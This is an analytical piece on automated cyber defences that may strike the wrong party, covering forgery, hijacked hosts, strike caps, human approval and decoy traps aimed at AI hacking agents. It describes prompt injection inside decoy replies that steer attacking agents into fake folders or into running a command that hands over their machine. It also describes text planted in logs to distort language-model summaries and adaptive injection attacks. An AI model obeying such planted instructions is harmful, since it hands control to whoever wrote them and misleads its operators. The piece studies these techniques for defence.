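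Requiring more evidence of the same kind does not protect against a consistent forger. *ARCANE* (2026) describes a way to recognise attackers by accumulating signals over several campaigns instead of judging each signal alone. A longer record reduces chance errors, but a forger who imitates the same party in every campaign adds false evidence each time.

To guard against planted content, a defensive AI should check claims against a source that the attacker cannot alter. Detectors that look for hidden instructions can miss a plain false claim. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* gives the example of DataSentinel, which raises no alert when the text contains no instruction. False claims do not always work, though. The same paper cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. A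 defence could check such a claim against the audit records, provided that whoever submits the code cannot alter them.

Even several independent sources cannot show whether the owner of a hijacked host is involved.

### Asking the accused owner

The owner often has evidence that nobody else can get. Pierre Bourdon, for example, could show that no attack traffic had left his relay. The owner of a hijacked host can also find the intruder, preserve the evidence and clean the machine, which may make a strike unnecessary.

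A denial alone is weak evidence of innocence, since guilty parties also deny involvement. If 100 percent of innocent owners and 90 percent of guilty ones deny an accusation, a denial reduces the odds of guilt by only a tenth. The defender should ask for evidence it can verify, such as traffic records from the hosting company. This works much better for a single server than for a government that another country has imitated, because few governments would show their intelligence records to an accuser.

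The defender must also warn the right person. An intruder who controls a server may read email sent to its owner, so a warning could prompt the intruder to destroy evidence. Contacting the hosting company through details published somewhere other than the server reduces this risk, unless the company is complicit.

It also matters whether the owner can answer before the defender acts. The complaints about Tor relays did reach their owners, but some hosting companies had already suspended the servers, so the owners had to argue their case with their servers already down. A defender that must act at once can briefly block the traffic while it waits for an answer.

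### Limits on what the software may do

A defence that may act only inside its own network cannot break into a framed party's server or wipe a hijacked one. Kott and colleagues applied a strict form of this rule by confining their agent to the computer where it resides. The rule must also bar complaints, because complaints put the Tor relays offline. Even then, the defence can block a framed party from the defender's network. The rule also does not protect the defender's own systems. Microsoft Defender was acting inside the organisation it was protecting when it deleted databases and when it disabled all 18 accounts in Enriquez's test.

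Reversible steps limit that damage only if somebody notices the mistake in time to undo it, so the safest steps expire automatically. If a block expires after ten minutes unless fresh evidence arrives, a forger who wants to cut off a bank for a whole day has to renew the forgery at least every ten minutes, or about 144 times. Packets are easy to send, so this would not stop a determined forger. But it gives investigators more traffic to trace, and the block ends soon after the forgeries stop.

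A cap on how many strikes a defence may carry out before a person reviews them limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. If each mistaken strike does damage *C*, a cap of *m* strikes limits the total to *mC*. With a cap of three, Enriquez's simulated intruder could have disabled three accounts instead of 18. If one of them belonged to the only administrator, the organisation might still have been locked out, so important accounts need a lower cap than ordinary ones.

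The cap should also count affected systems rather than decisions. In 2013, a few faulty detections by Microsoft's antivirus software affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Like a cap, sending a new signature to a small share of customers first would limit such an error.

An attacker can use up a cap on strikes by provoking the software into hitting unimportant machines before the real attack begins. Separate caps for different parts of the network make this harder. When the software reaches a cap, it should call a person and continue with milder measures, because switching off would leave the network undefended.

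If a language model chooses the response, ordinary software has to enforce these limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from models under nine kinds of protection. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in separate application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Counting strikes, or checking a target against a list, is at least as simple for software as spotting a known secret, though recognising a wrong target is harder.

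### How attackers shelter behind a protected list

A defender can list critical systems that its software may never strike automatically, such as hospitals, banks and its own administrators' accounts. ThreatSTOP partly did this after the bank spoofing by exempting more addresses. If a hosting company had put Tor's directory authorities on such a list, forged packets would not have led it to block them.

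Attackers can exploit a list of systems that the defence must never block. If a rule exempts a hospital's address from all filtering, an attacker can flood the defender with packets that falsely carry that address. An intruder who takes over a computer at the hospital gets the same protection without faking the address. Inside a network, the software that defenders use to manage their computers is an obvious candidate for the list, yet Balassone and colleagues' agents often took over such software. Keeping the list secret helps only for a while, because attackers can work out what is on it by observing which systems the defence never blocks.

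An exemption list based on appearance is even weaker, as Bar and Cohen showed by disguising a malicious script as an exempt database file.

A list of protected systems is safer if it restricts the response without switching off detection. For a listed hospital, the defence could keep monitoring traffic, discard individual harmful packets and alert a person, without disconnecting the hospital. It could also identify the hospital by a cryptographic key instead of an address. This would stop an attacker who forges the hospital's address, but not one who has hijacked a hospital machine, since that intruder may be able to use the key.

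Any list also leaves out most innocent parties. Bourdon's relay would probably not have been on one, and a forger who cannot get a bank blocked may target a smaller victim instead.

### Human approval

A person who approves each strike adds protection only if they have evidence the software lacks or can judge the evidence better. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example sees only the marks the software used, and approves 95 percent of proposed strikes whether the evidence is genuine or forged. The probability that the target of an approved strike is guilty is still 94.3 percent. If the reviewer also asked the accused party's hosting company for its records, that check could serve as the second test and raise the probability to 99.4 percent.

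People, not software, sent the American strike team to Abu Dhabi in 1998. Today a reviewer may see only a language model's summary of the logs, not the original evidence. Pandey and Bhujang found that text planted in the logs can distort such a summary, in which case the reviewer approves or rejects the attacker's version of events.

Reviewers are also overloaded. In *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response*, Huang, Robin and colleagues (2025) describe analysts who receive so many poorly explained false alarms that they respond late or miss attacks. An attacker can make this worse by provoking more alarms. Huang and colleagues add that common explanation methods show which inputs influenced a model's prediction but do not adequately explain the system's choice of action. They propose software that first states the security goal it is pursuing. This could help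 a reviewer understand the purpose of a strike, but it would not show whether the evidence is real.

Human judgement is still valuable where people can read the records themselves. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, five people who read the records caused far less disruption than the automated defenders. A useful approval procedure would give the reviewer the original records and at least one source that the attacker could not have altered. It would also let the reviewer order a temporary block when the evidence is unclear, so that they can refuse a strike without letting the attack continue.

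The table rates how well each rule, used alone, protects the innocent party. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Rule | Forged source | Hijacked host | Planted content | Imitated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks that are costly to forge | Good, with a completed connection | Poor: the traffic is genuine | Poor: the text can arrive normally | Fair: fails against stolen tools |
| Independent sources | Good | Poor: all may correctly name the machine | Good if the attacker cannot write to one of them | Fair: one break-in may supply several |
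| Asking the owner | Good: the owner can check what was sent | Good: the owner can remove the intruder | Good if the owner knows what the file is for | Poor: guilty parties deny it too |
| Acting only in one's own network | Fair: a block still does harm | Fair: a block still does harm | Poor: the damage is internal | Good: rules out a counterattack |
| Reversible steps | Fair | Good: can stop the attack and spare the data | Fair: systems may still go offline | Fair: an accusation may do lasting harm |
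| Cap on strikes | Fair | Fair | Fair: one vital file may be enough | Poor: one strike may start a conflict |
| Protected list | Good for those listed | Good for a listed owner, but shelters the intruder | Fair: malware may copy a listed file | Good for those listed |
| Human approval | Good only with other evidence | Good only with other evidence | Good only with other evidence | Good only with other evidence |

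No single rule protects against all four tricks, but some combinations nearly do. Briefly blocking the suspected system within the defender's own network, then questioning its owner, would have done little harm in the Tor case or to a hijacked host. Defending against planted content also requires caps and reversible steps, because the defender's own files are at risk.

### Traps that strike whoever attacks

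Another way to avoid choosing the wrong target is to set a trap and let the attacker walk into it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built such a trap, called Mantis, for language-model agents that carry out attacks (*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024).

Mantis runs decoy services with obvious weaknesses alongside the defender's real services. When a visitor exploits a decoy, the decoy replies with text that an AI agent reads as an instruction but a person using an ordinary screen would not see. In the passive version, the text sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes its time and its operator's money. In the active version, the text gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine.

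The main tests used three attacking agents, powered by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines rated "very easy". Pasquini and colleagues chose easy machines because the agents usually failed on harder ones even without the defence, Mantis, which would have made its effect hard to measure. Mantis cut the agents' success rate from at least 60 percent to less than 3 percent, and it trapped them or took over their machines in about 95 percent of runs. The tests ran on isolated systems, and newer models have long since replaced the ones used.

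An attacker would find it hard to aim this trap at a bystander. The reply goes to whoever opened the connection, so forging a source address or imitating another group does not redirect it. An attacker might instead steer someone else's agent into the decoy, for instance by planting instructions on a page the agent reads. The Mantis experiments did not test this.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that anyone who exploits a decoy's weakness is probably malicious, but this evidence of hostile intent is also weaker than it first appears. Their file-server decoy reacts to an anonymous login, which some public file servers offer. Mantis can also hide a hint in a decoy's greeting telling agents that the service is vulnerable, so it may encourage the behaviour it then treats as proof of malice.

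The active version has a more serious problem, because the attacker may have rented or hijacked the machine that runs the agent. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents worked from a Modal customer's application, and a successful counterstrike might have given Hugging Face access to that customer's system. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender could seize the attacker's machine or use it to enter the attacker's network, but they did not test the trap on hijacked machines. They acknowledge the legal and ethical problems of hacking back. *Say Shibboleth*, which shares two authors with the Mantis paper, now calls such methods "not generally applicable" because of these problems.

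### Why fixed traps stopped working

The defences that followed Mantis relied less on hidden instructions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 2025 defence called "Cloak, Honey, Trap", which places misleading material where an agent will find it. The agent then follows false leads, wastes its budget and reports incorrect findings to its operator.

Newer models largely ignore fixed traps. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed traps, including kinds used by Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Four attacking models each had three attempts to exploit each of 15 web applications with known flaws.

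| Defence | Pairs in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps together | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, a decoy with scripted replies | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, a decoy with replies written by a language model | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The agents noticed the fixed traps but ignored six because the bait did not fit what they were already investigating, and abandoned five after one or two checks. The other two used misleading text formats, which the agents corrected before continuing their attacks.

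*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) found that none of the prompt injections in two older test collections worked against GPT-5.4. *Say Shibboleth* reports that injections are unreliable against models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal to the attacker that the system is a trap.

These models are still not immune to prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) let an attacking model revise its text after each failure. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had up to 150 queries, but only 66 percent at the largest budget. A decoy may meet an agent only once, which gives its designers less chance to revise its text, although they could rehearse against publicly available models.

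Attackers can also learn what decoys look like. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave some attacking agents a prompt that explained the known signs of decoys. Those agents identified 97 percent of decoys, compared with 19 percent for agents without the prompt, and rarely mistook the real service for a decoy. *Rouxii* also shows that an attacker can make one type of decoy report false information. Before accusing anyone based on a decoy's evidence, a defender therefore needs to check that the attacker has not tampered with the decoy.

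### Decoys that divert suspects

A decoy can also protect a system by drawing attackers away from it, without damaging anything of theirs. *Optional Traps* (2026) explains that a decoy has no real purpose and therefore no ordinary visitors, so any contact with it is suspicious. It also notes that few studies compare systems that use deception with equally well-secured systems that have no decoys.

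AgentSnare advertises a fake maintenance login in places where people testing a website's security usually look. A visitor who tries to log in enters a fake computer system. When they ask for a file that does not yet exist, a small language model generates one that fits what they have already seen. Ordinary software then records the made-up facts so later answers stay consistent. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar lure into an isolated shadow system.

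Agents spent about half of their actions inside AgentSnare's decoy, and 648 of the 724 successes they claimed relied on evidence from it. Only 29 of the 60 pairs could show a benefit, because the attackers failed on the rest even without a defence. AgentSnare did not fail in any of those 29, but a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent would still be plausible. Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSnare against Rouxii's decoy-aware agent, running on GPT-5.4. That agent exploited three of the 15 applications when it faced no defence and none when it faced AgentSnare.

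The application works as before, and AgentSnare does not classify visitors as hostile or harmless. Only visitors who follow the bait reach the decoy, and an attacker cannot send someone else there by forging their address.

*Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and Voltani, 2026) describes a riskier form of diversion for industrial equipment. Its system, Talos, places a gate in front of a controller, the computer that operates a machine such as a water pump. The gate blocks commands that could damage the equipment. If it classifies a visitor as hostile, it silently connects them to a copy of the controller that accepts every command and reports success.

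The test of Talos used 2,400 attacking agents, all running on one model altered so that it would not refuse harmful tasks. The agents were instructed to set every control value they could reach to its maximum. The gate let 1,427 commands through to the protected controller, which was simulated, but a separate check in the controller rejected them all, so no command took effect.

Diversion did less to protect the equipment than the design suggests. Going by the published rates, the gate diverted only about a quarter of the agents. Refusals at the gate and in the controller protected the equipment from the rest. Some of those refusals depend only on what a command would do, so an attacker cannot weaken them by impersonating someone else.

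The mirror mainly added information about the attackers, but little of it would help identify the culprit. The agents used a widely available software library. On forms that asked who they were, they entered invented organisations such as "ABC Corporation", and a forger could just as easily enter a real competitor's name.

### What a wrongly diverted user would suffer

The main results for AgentSnare and Talos come from tests without legitimate users, so they do not show how often either system would catch one by mistake. The possible harm from such a mistake differs greatly between the two systems.

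| Defence | What sets it off | What an innocent visitor could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis, active version | Exploiting a decoy, or just logging in anonymously | A break-in on their own machine |
| Mantis, passive version | The same | Wasted time and computing costs |
| AgentSnare | Following bait to a fake login | Wasted time and false findings |
| Talos | The gate's judgement that they are hostile | Believing that real equipment has obeyed them |

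The innocent visitor most likely to encounter AgentSnare is a security tester hired by the website's owner. If the tester uses an AI agent, the agent may report invented flaws and miss the real ones, as the attacking agents did. The owner can avoid this by telling testers about the decoy or switching it off during the test. A search engine's crawler might also follow the bait, but this would do it little harm.

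A mistake by Talos could cause physical damage. Suppose an engineer uses an unfamiliar program to slow down an overheating pump, and the gate classifies the program as hostile. The mirror shows that the pump has slowed, while the real pump keeps running at full speed. The engineer has no reason to check, because everything on the screen looks right.

As a partial safeguard, Talos's gate never blocks an emergency stop, even from an untrusted visitor. But Dell'Omo and Voltani write that a diverted agent never reaches the real plant again, so it is unclear whether a stop command would get through after diversion. Six of the commands the gate let through in the test were stop commands. They report that the controller rejected those too, but do not explain why. The agents may have sent values outside the permitted range. The system still needs a test with valid stop commands from a real operator's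 software.

An attacker could also try to cause such a diversion on purpose. Talos keeps a separate reputation for each identity, so an intruder who sent hostile commands under the engineer's identity might get the engineer diverted. The experiment did not test this.

An open refusal would be safer for the engineer, because an error message would show that something was wrong and that the pump needed attention. The mirror hides the mistake from the person best able to notice it. A defender who still wants to study attackers could use the mirror only for visitors without legitimate access to the equipment, and send anyone using an operator's credentials a plain refusal and a number to call.
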